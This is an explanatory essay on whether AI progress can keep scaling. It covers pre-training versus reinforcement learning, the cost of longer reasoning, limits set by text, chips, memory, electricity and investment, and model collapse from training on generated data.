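GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, became the standard example of disappointing pre-training. OpenAI was aiming for another tenfold jump in scale and had to spread the training over several computing clusters, according to staff remarks collected in *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes. The model cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token. Yet in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

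A model can score worse than a rival and still be on the scaling trend. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimated the trend from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, so better methods would have had little time to affect it. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and its benchmark scores were on or above the trend. This is decent evidence that the scaling trend still held, but weaker evidence that overall progress had not slowed, because GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4, and two years of better methods should have lifted its scores clearly above a trend based on compute alone.

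OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first numbered GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the drop by cost. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. Reasoning methods then improved the later training so much that a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the newer post-training matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

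OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks that the company lacked the time, the RL tasks and the compute for experiments, which need more compute on a larger model, and that competitors were already ahead in coding. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, including experiments, still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

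The two models therefore show that pre-training had become a less efficient way to improve models than RL, but they are weak evidence on whether it had stopped working. The wider record supports this. Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 3 hours. Tripling the compute could not have produced that increase under any published scaling law, so most of it must have come from better methods, RL and longer reasoning.

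Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up reinforcement learning (RL), and in 2026 it apparently did. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips used for AI). It also reports plans for 400,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

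Neither source gives the length of the run or the share that went into pre-training, so nobody outside OpenAI can use Astra to check the scaling law. The sharp improvement in OpenAI's log-perplexity record from GPT-5.3 onwards is better evidence. RL on checkable tasks does not aim at predicting ordinary text, so the most natural explanation is that pre-training had started to produce gains again, through more compute, better data or better methods. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how much each contributed.

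### Where reinforcement learning levels off

Researchers have studied pre-training for longer than RL, and the published laws for RL are less mature. In the largest public study, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour. Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training favoured the correct ones. The team held back 1,000 problems and measured the pass rate on them as training went on. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

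pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) × 1 / (1 + (M/C)^k)

C is the compute spent on RL so far, M is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and k sets how steeply it improves. With k = 2, about the value the team measured for its best recipe in one comparison, the model has made 50% of the gain at M, 80% at twice M, 94% at four times M and 99% at ten times M, so more of the same training after that adds almost nothing.

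When the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, it closely predicted the next 50,000. The team also found that the ceiling depends on the recipe. In an early version of the method, doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing the model to write answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but also raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked best in short runs fell behind in long ones, so a developer who picks a method from small experiments can end up with a lower ceiling than necessary.

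Starting from a stronger model also helped. The much larger Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute, and the limit on its performance was much higher. So pre-training and RL complement each other, and a developer whose model no longer improves with more RL can build a better base model and run RL again on that.

The curve therefore doesn't prove that RL itself is running out. It applies to one model practising repeatedly on one fixed set of problems, whereas companies keep adding new problems and new kinds of task. But Khatri and colleagues leave it to future work to find out how the ceiling changes with model size, pre-training and the supply of problems, which we would need to know to forecast how far RL can go.

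More recent work suggests that most training runs end long before the plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a simpler rule, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, fits the data about as well as the S-curve. Extrapolations from either were reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics and average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning. They can help developers plan the next training run, but are little help in predicting whether a hundred times as much RL would still produce worthwhile gains.

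### New abilities or better odds?

Another worry is that RL only helps a model find answers it could already produce. If so, the base model limits what any amount of RL can achieve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to RL-trained versions of the same models, and ran similar tests on code and on problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

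An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of its attempts. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 5% and the trained model 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly have solved both, while the trained model will have solved only one. RL has made the model much more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

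Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, since a model that guesses 128 times will sometimes hit the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes. It had solved 24 of 25 very hard school mathematics problems with at least one sound chain of reasoning. The pattern also appeared in coding, where passing a full set of tests by luck is harder. They also found that distillation from a stronger model did widen the range of problems the student model could solve.

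Other researchers dispute the conclusion. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier project, ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported strategies that the base model did not have. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can give a model abilities beyond those of its base model, if the trainer uses a curriculum, a planned order of tasks. These claims are compatible with the measurements of Yue and colleagues, who tested the RL methods of early 2025 on fairly small models and suggested that longer training and practice with tools might do better.

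For long tasks, the dispute may matter less than it seems. In a task of 1,000 steps where any error causes failure, a model with 95% accuracy per step would need more than 10^22 attempts to have a good chance of one success, so in practice it cannot do the task. If RL raises its accuracy to 99.9%, it succeeds 37% of the time. The model can now do a task it could not do before, even though it has learned nothing new about any single step. Even where 128 attempts are practical, someone still has to recognise the correct one, which is often the hard part outside mathematics and code.

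I therefore treat the finding as a real limit on exploration, which matters most for problems that need an idea the base model would never produce.

### The cost of longer reasoning

RL also teaches a model to make good use of longer reasoning, and Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of RL's benefit comes from that longer reasoning. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in 2024, both showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. With 100 times the inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times the RL compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

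One reason is that RL gives the model little to learn from. In pre-training, the algorithm corrects the model after every token, whereas in RL the model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

RL was still good value at first because developers had spent so little on it. The table applies Ord's reasoning to a model whose pre-training costs 1 unit. Each row has ten times the RL of the row above, and each increase brings roughly the same gain, which Ord equates with tripling the length of the model's reasoning.

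| RL compute, relative to pre-training | Total training cost | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 100% | 2 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 450% |

A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. That October, Ord thought the other leading companies were close behind and expected at most one more cheap tenfold increase. After that, he argued, developers would have to rely on longer reasoning, which, unlike training, they pay for every time someone uses the model.

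Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning is often the cheaper option when a model can already do a task. Its main objection is that the cost of any fixed level of performance falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it could cost $500 two years later.

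Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its chart, Ord estimated the slopes from a handful of points, and better RL methods can change those slopes. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as a common older one, though with far less compute than o1 or o3 used. Doubling the slope on Ord's chart would reduce the required increase in RL compute from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. His figure is therefore an unreliable basis for a forecast, though it describes two early models fairly.

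The falling price is good evidence against the claim that capable AI will stay expensive, but it doesn't settle whether the best available models will get cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen very quickly, but it notes that much of the progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. If each year's best model needs ten times as much reasoning as the last, prices must fall tenfold a year to keep the best available performance from getting more expensive. With only a fivefold fall, users would pay twice as much each year. Epoch AI itself warns that the price trend may slow, since very small models may never become good agents and benchmarks tend to overstate the abilities of distilled models.

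A larger inference bill isn't always a bad sign, because the model may be doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on the same task. A model that writes a whole program will use more tokens than one that fixes a single line, just as a person would need more hours, so it is more useful to compare the model's cost with the cost of paying a person for the same work. Redwood Research thinks that most recent progress probably doesn't depend on unsustainable growth in inference compute.

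### Has each new method made up for the limits of the last?

So far, RL and longer reasoning have kept capability rising, while pre-training has added little. Ord warned in October 2025 that further gains from RL would take much more compute, yet the ECI kept rising at its earlier pace through September 2026. Either RL became more efficient than he expected or larger training runs made up the difference, and OpenAI's account of Astra suggests some of both.

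This record is encouraging but short. The focus shifted from pre-training to RL once, and then larger runs returned, which is too little history to show that a new method will always be found in time. Part of the gain also cannot be repeated, because a company can raise RL from 1% to 100% of its pre-training compute only once. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that RL compute, then growing about tenfold every four months, could not keep growing that fast for much more than a year.

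Further gains from scale now depend on raising the whole training budget. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, and at constant prices, the hundredfold increase in the pre-training example would take a little over three years, and a 10,000-fold increase in RL would take almost seven. Better methods can shorten those times, as they did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

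## Could data, computing power, electricity or money run out?

Developers can keep multiplying their training budgets only while they can get more text, chips, electricity and money. Memory chips are already scarce. Money could become scarce at any time, because the leading AI companies' spending on computing grows three- or fourfold a year. Text for pre-training will probably last until about 2028, and developers have several ways to make it last longer.

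### How much human text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much public text people have written, and the team later updated the estimate with figures for 2024. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in every figure, they put the total at 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, but developers can use the same text several times, which the team treated as equivalent to having three to five times as much. Epoch AI's summary of the update, also titled *Will we run out of data?*, puts the total adjusted for quality and repeated use at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

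In 2024 the largest training datasets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, while the supply of web text grows by at most 10% a year. At that pace, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues expect a single training run to use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. This would happen about a year earlier if developers train models on more text than is optimal for the training budget, as they often do.

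Leading companies no longer publish the size of their datasets, but the amount of computation used in training gives a rough estimate. The largest training run listed by Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a pre-training run of that size needs about 41 trillion tokens, or a seventh of the stock. Grok 4 probably used fewer, since much of its computation seems to have gone into reinforcement learning. At that ratio, computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a run that used the whole stock would need roughly 50 times as much computation as Grok 4.

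An earlier version of the forecast, cited in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), wrongly predicted that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. It didn't run out, partly because carefully filtered web text turned out to train models at least as well as books and other selected sources. The updated forecast could also be wrong if developers find a way to use text they now throw away.

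AI developers could also look for text elsewhere. Social media and private messages hold perhaps 2,000 trillion tokens, which would postpone the shortage by about a year and a half, but training on them would violate users' privacy and risk lawsuits. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Images and video are equivalent to very roughly 1,650 trillion tokens, which Villalobos and colleagues consider too little to prevent a shortage. They think synthetic data is more promising, and *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes one way to produce it from human text.

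A shortage of text would limit pre-training but not reinforcement learning (RL), which instead needs tasks and ways to check the results. Most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 came from RL and longer reasoning, so running out of new text would probably slow progress rather than stop it.

### What repeated text is worth

Developers can also make a model read the same text again. To find out how quickly text loses its value, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and fitted this formula:

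D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens in the dataset, and R is the number of times the model trains on them after the first pass. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have trained the model equally well. R* sets how slowly the text loses its value with repetition, and it was about 15 in the experiments.

| Passes over the dataset | Equivalent passes over fresh text | Average value of a repeated token |
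|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 2.0 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 91% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 80% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 63% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 36% |
| No limit | 16 | 0% |

Training a model on the same text four times does almost no harm. A model trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. Forty passes take ten times as much computation as four, but are worth only four times as much fresh text as four passes are. This estimate is too optimistic for heavy repetition, because the formula behind it doesn't allow for extra passes making a model worse. In the experiments they sometimes did, for example in models trained for 44 passes.

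In September 2026, Chai and Xiong published less favourable measurements in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*. They directly compared models trained on repeated text with models trained on fresh text. At up to 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth on average only half as much as fresh ones after four or five passes. Five passes over a text would then be worth about three times as much as one pass, compared with 4.5 times under the older formula. The 300 trillion tokens already include a fourfold benefit from repetition, and cutting that benefit to threefold would bring forward the date at which text runs out by only about four months.

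Chai and Xiong's second finding, which matters more for very large models, is that the harm from repetition depends on the number of extra passes divided by the number of different tokens per parameter. If a developer makes a model ten times larger but keeps the same text and the same number of passes, the harm grows about twelvefold. In experiments with a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. Beyond a certain point, any use of additional computation made the predicted loss worse, so larger pre-training runs would no longer help.

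But that limit depends on the training method, which Chai and Xiong kept the same throughout. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) extended the limit much further by changing the method. They gave their models only 200 million tokens but as much computation as would help. With standard training, models beyond a certain size got worse because they memorised the text instead of learning general patterns. The team then used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero and makes memorising harder. With this change, performance kept improving as models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further.

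| Training method | Best loss on 200 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 (estimated limit for ever larger models) |
| Strong weight decay and averaging | 3.17 (estimated limit for ever more and larger models) |

Standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row. That figure is an extrapolation to unlimited computation, but the team achieved a factor of 3.75 with five models it trained, each with 1.4 billion parameters. Developers wouldn't have to run all the models afterwards, because distilling eight models into a single small one kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

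If the factor of five holds for frontier models, it would make up for almost two years of growth in datasets. But the largest dataset in these experiments had only 1.6 billion tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of what frontier models were trained on in 2024. Training the five models also took more than 5,000 times as much computation as training one optimally sized model on a single pass through the same text, so developers can make up for scarce text this way only if computing power stays plentiful.

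### Chips, memory and longer training runs

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined four possible limits on further growth: electricity, chip production, data and the "latency wall", a limit on training speed caused by unavoidable delays within the computation. Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 400 times as many as were used to train Grok 4, would probably be feasible by 2030. In *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025), it similarly judged that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck. Google DeepMind commissioned the 2025 report, although Epoch AI says the views are its own.

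Both studies are about what is possible, but a company would still have to pay for such a run and find enough training data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a pre-training run of 2 × 10^29 operations needs about 800 trillion tokens, far more than the central estimate of the stock of human text. Developers would have to put much of the computation into RL, or rely on synthetic data and methods like those of Kim and colleagues.

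Chip production is growing more slowly than training compute has. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute grew fivefold a year partly because developers trained for longer and used a larger share of the world's chips, and neither trend can continue forever.

Epoch AI's *Longest training run* reports that the time frontier models spend in training has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. On current trends, frontier training runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Developers could then use more chips at once, but they would need an even larger share of the chip supply.

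That share can still grow, as the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* indicates. But a company that uses a tenth of the world's AI chips and quadruples its computing power every year would need all of them in about five years if the world's total grew 2.5-fold a year. Once training runs stop getting longer and companies' shares stop growing, training compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips, which is currently 2.5-fold a year, instead of fivefold.

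Memory is the part in shortest supply. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, which manufacturers make from the same silicon wafers as the memory in phones and computers. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites market surveys in which contract prices for ordinary memory rose 80% to 90% in a single quarter, going into early 2026. It also reports that the chairman of SK Group, which owns a major memory maker, expects the shortage to last until 2030 and capacity to double in five years, which is growth of only about 15% a year.

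AI companies can still get more memory by outbidding other buyers. Fast memory for AI chips took up 23% of wafer output, so its share could roughly quadruple at most. Manufacturers also fit more memory onto each wafer over time. So far the shortage has raised costs more visibly than it has reduced deliveries. By Epoch AI's count, the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

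### Electricity and local opposition

OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and Epoch AI reports an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI would need to add about ten in two years. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* puts the total capacity due to open by 2027 at 38 gigawatts, so OpenAI alone would need more than a quarter of it.

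Many Americans don't want data centres nearby. On 3 November 2026, towns and counties in ten states voted on measures about them. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counts 44 restrictions that passed, 21 of them in Ohio, and one vote in the industry's favour, in Harwood, North Dakota. Across all the measures, 77% of voters rejected data centre development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Other trackers give slightly different totals. Voters were worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water. The measures range from temporary pauses to permanent bans. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that voters in one place in Kansas approved a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

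These votes have had little effect on the supply of computing power so far. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans across the country had delayed only three projects, which total 2.3 gigawatts, or 6% of the capacity due by 2027. A company that one town rejects can usually build in another. It is also unclear whether the new measures apply to projects already under way.

State governments could disrupt construction plans much more than towns could. Thornton and Ford report in *US midterms* that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centre projects until the state has written stricter rules. A halt across Texas would rule out far more sites than a ban in a single town. It would mainly affect projects that have not started, so it would affect training most from about 2028.

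OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest projects face delays, according to Tom's Hardware. Supplying one gigawatt takes 33 to 50 such sites. Small sites work well for inference because each user's request needs only a few chips. Training a single model across many of them is harder because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

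### What slower growth in computing power would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay more capable AI agents. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is research compute. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by efficiency in the first equation, and efficiency improves through experiments in the second. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

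If research compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency soon grows at λ/β times that rate. At that point, the extra experiments exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If training and research compute both grow at the rate g, then:

growth rate of the time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The team estimated it at 0.45 by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in each family share the same methods. An earlier estimate for OpenAI put λ/β at 0.95. With these values, the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as computing power. Halving the growth rate of compute, for example from fourfold to twofold a year, halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a doubling of the horizon that took 7 months would take 14.

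The team applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections from September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI agents would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend. Distant milestones are delayed the most because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slow period.

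The model makes the strong assumption that research compute is the only limit on better methods. This excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research so much that progress no longer depends on more chips. Including human researchers changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth cutting the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The Llama and Qwen results also show slightly diminishing returns for the largest models, and when the team allowed for this, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. The diminishing returns could be due to chance, since the data cover only two model families.

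Events since then have not matched the model well. METR estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. OpenAI's computing capacity grew only about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, which according to the model should have slightly less than tripled the horizon each year. RL and longer reasoning probably account for much of the difference. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is also ahead of the team's baseline trend. The forecast dates are therefore too late, and progress is less closely tied to compute than the equations imply.

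The model is still useful for estimating the size of a slowdown. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, its exponential growth rate would fall by 43%. A time horizon that now doubles every four months would then double about every seven months, close to the pace from 2019 to 2025. A supply limit of this kind would clearly slow progress but not come close to stalling it.

### Money

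OpenAI's projections slow down for financial reasons as much as physical ones, because its compute bill can't triple every year for long. The latest figures on spending are large but unaudited:

| Company | Spending | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI's figure for one quarter |
| OpenAI | $50 billion on computing in 2026 | Testimony by its president about the full year |
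| Meta | $125–145 billion of capital spending in 2026 | The company's own guidance |

Anthropic's quarterly figure amounts to almost $40 billion a year, about 90 times the $433 million it spent in 2023, as Epoch AI reports. OpenAI's $50 billion is triple what it spent in 2025. If OpenAI tripled its spending every year, it would spend $150 billion in 2027, $450 billion in 2028 and $1.35 trillion in 2029, or about 4% of US economic output. Unless its revenue grew almost as fast, investors would have to cover an enormous gap. Spending growth is therefore very likely to slow before 2030, even if chips and electricity are available.

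Investors could cause that slowdown much earlier. Suppose a company receives $30 billion from customers and $20 billion from investors this year, and spends it all on computing. Next year its revenue more than doubles, to $70 billion.

| | This year | Next year, confident investors | Next year, disappointed investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| Money from investors | $20 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion |
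| Computing budget | $50 billion | $150 billion | $90 billion |
| Growth | – | 3-fold | 1.8-fold |

If disappointed investors held their spending steady instead of increasing it, the growth rate of the computing budget would fall by almost half. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a four-month doubling time would then lengthen to about seven and a half months.

If investors lowered their estimate of an AI company's future profits, the company would have to sell a larger share of itself to raise the same sum, and lenders would charge it more interest. It would then keep using the chips it has but cancel or delay orders for data centres due to open in a year or two. Builders and chip makers would lose those orders and expand less, so computing power would remain scarce for a while even if investors changed their minds. Meanwhile, the company's next models would improve less than planned, making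 it harder to win the customers who would have restored investors' confidence.

The latest report from Stanford University's AI100 project concludes that AI "is not yet paying its way", according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*.

Demand, however, is growing quickly. Google's chief executive said in May 2026 that its systems processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, about seven times as many as a year earlier. This is good evidence that people use AI more, but weaker evidence that they pay more for it, because Google gives away many AI features and longer reasoning uses more tokens per question. The memory shortage is better evidence of willingness to pay, since companies kept buying as prices rose. Much of that money may itself come from investors, though, so it could run out for the same reasons.

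The largest technology companies depend less on outside money. Meta can pay for much of its spending from advertising profits, and the spending would stop only if its management changed its mind. Meta has also considered selling spare computing power to other companies. This could bring in revenue, but it may mean that Meta has bought more than it needs.

A financial crash would also leave the existing chips in place. Frontier developers use only a minority of the world's AI computing power, so those that survived could rent chips cheaply from companies that no longer needed them. And because chips improve, a company with a flat budget can buy somewhat more computing power each year. A crash could slow progress sharply for several years, but on its own it probably wouldn't bring progress near zero.

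### Which limit comes first?

The table ranks the limits by how soon each could slow the growth of training. The dates for money and electricity are judgements from the evidence above, while the others come from published estimates.

| Limit | When it could bind | What developers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and chips | Already, perhaps until 2030 | Pay more, outbid other buyers |
| Investors' money | At any time, and very likely before 2030 at current growth rates | Earn more revenue, rely on large profitable companies |
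| Length of training runs | About 2027 (2025 to 2029) | Use more chips at once |
| Electricity and permission to build | About 2028 | Move elsewhere, split work between small sites |
| Human text | About 2028 (2026 to 2032) | Repeat text, use other data, shift to RL |
| Latency wall | Probably after 2030 | Unclear |

Reaching some of these limits would postpone others. If a shortage of money or chips slows the growth of training runs, developers will also use up text more slowly and need fewer new power stations. A shortage of text would bring the other limits closer, because the best-tested ways to get more from the same text need far more computation.

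Running out of money is the most serious of these risks, even though memory runs short first. When memory or building sites are scarce, growth slows, but companies can still spend their budgets on other things, such as longer reasoning or better data. A shortage of money affects chips, electricity, data and researchers' salaries all at once, and investors can change their minds in weeks. Any of these shortages would cause a stall only if better methods also stopped making up for the missing inputs.

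## Does training on AI-generated data make models worse?

Developers who run short of human text can train on text that other models have written. In small experiments, models lost quality and variety within a few generations when each one trained only on the previous model's output. Developers can avoid most of this damage by keeping the original human text in the training data, and some kinds of AI-generated data make the next model better.

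### How rare facts disappear

When a model writes text, it produces a limited sample of everything it could have written, and rare things may be missing from that sample by chance. Suppose a model reproduces the frequencies in its training text perfectly and writes a new dataset of the same size, which becomes the only training data for the next model. A fact mentioned once in the original text has a 37% chance of being missing from the new text. If it is missing, the next model can't learn it, and neither can any model after that.

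| Mentions in the original text | Chance of loss after 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Average quality barely changes at first, because each lost fact was rare. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this stage early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output has lost most of its variety and no longer resembles the original data. The paper also shows that if the process runs for long enough with samples of a fixed size, chance alone reduces the output to a single repeated item.

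Real models also make errors that larger samples can't remove. A model may be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps. The training procedure may also favour some patterns over others. Each generation of models learns these errors from the last and adds its own.

### A worked example with a bell curve

Draw 100 numbers from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a variance of 1, where variance measures how widely the numbers spread. Fit a new curve to those 100 numbers, draw 100 more from the new curve, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. It is slightly too small on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. With n numbers per generation, the expected variance after t generations is:

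expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t

For 100 numbers and 100 generations, this is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original variance.

Statisticians can correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance at 1. The spread still shrinks in most runs, for the same reason that an investment with equal chances of gaining or losing 50% each year usually loses money over time. Its expected value never changes, but one good year and one bad year leave only 75% of the money. With the corrected estimate, the median variance after 100 generations is about 36% of its original value, while a few runs in which the variance has grown keep the average at 1. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance eventually shrinks to zero even with this correction.

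The variance shrinks much more slowly with more data. With 10,000 numbers per generation, the expected variance takes 10,000 generations to fall to 37% of its original value. If the sample starts at 100 and doubles every generation, the expected variance never falls below about 98%. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis, proves that such simple models collapse unless the data grow fast enough or remain available to later generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds that the data must grow even faster if the estimates are biased.

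Frontier training datasets are huge and have grown quickly, so sampling error alone should do little harm to common material. It can do more harm to rare material, because a fact mentioned only three times is a sample of three even in a dataset of trillions of tokens.

### Nine generations of a language model

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They then had the model continue each of many 64-token blocks with 64 tokens of its own, and trained the next generation on these continuations. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

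The researchers measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 34 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 34, so lower is better. OPT-125M scored 115 on the Wikipedia text before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In another version of the experiment, each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles, and perplexity stayed roughly between 32 and 42. Models in that version made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original articles may not explain the whole difference.

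The text got much stranger than you would expect from the scores. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but relevant text on church architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

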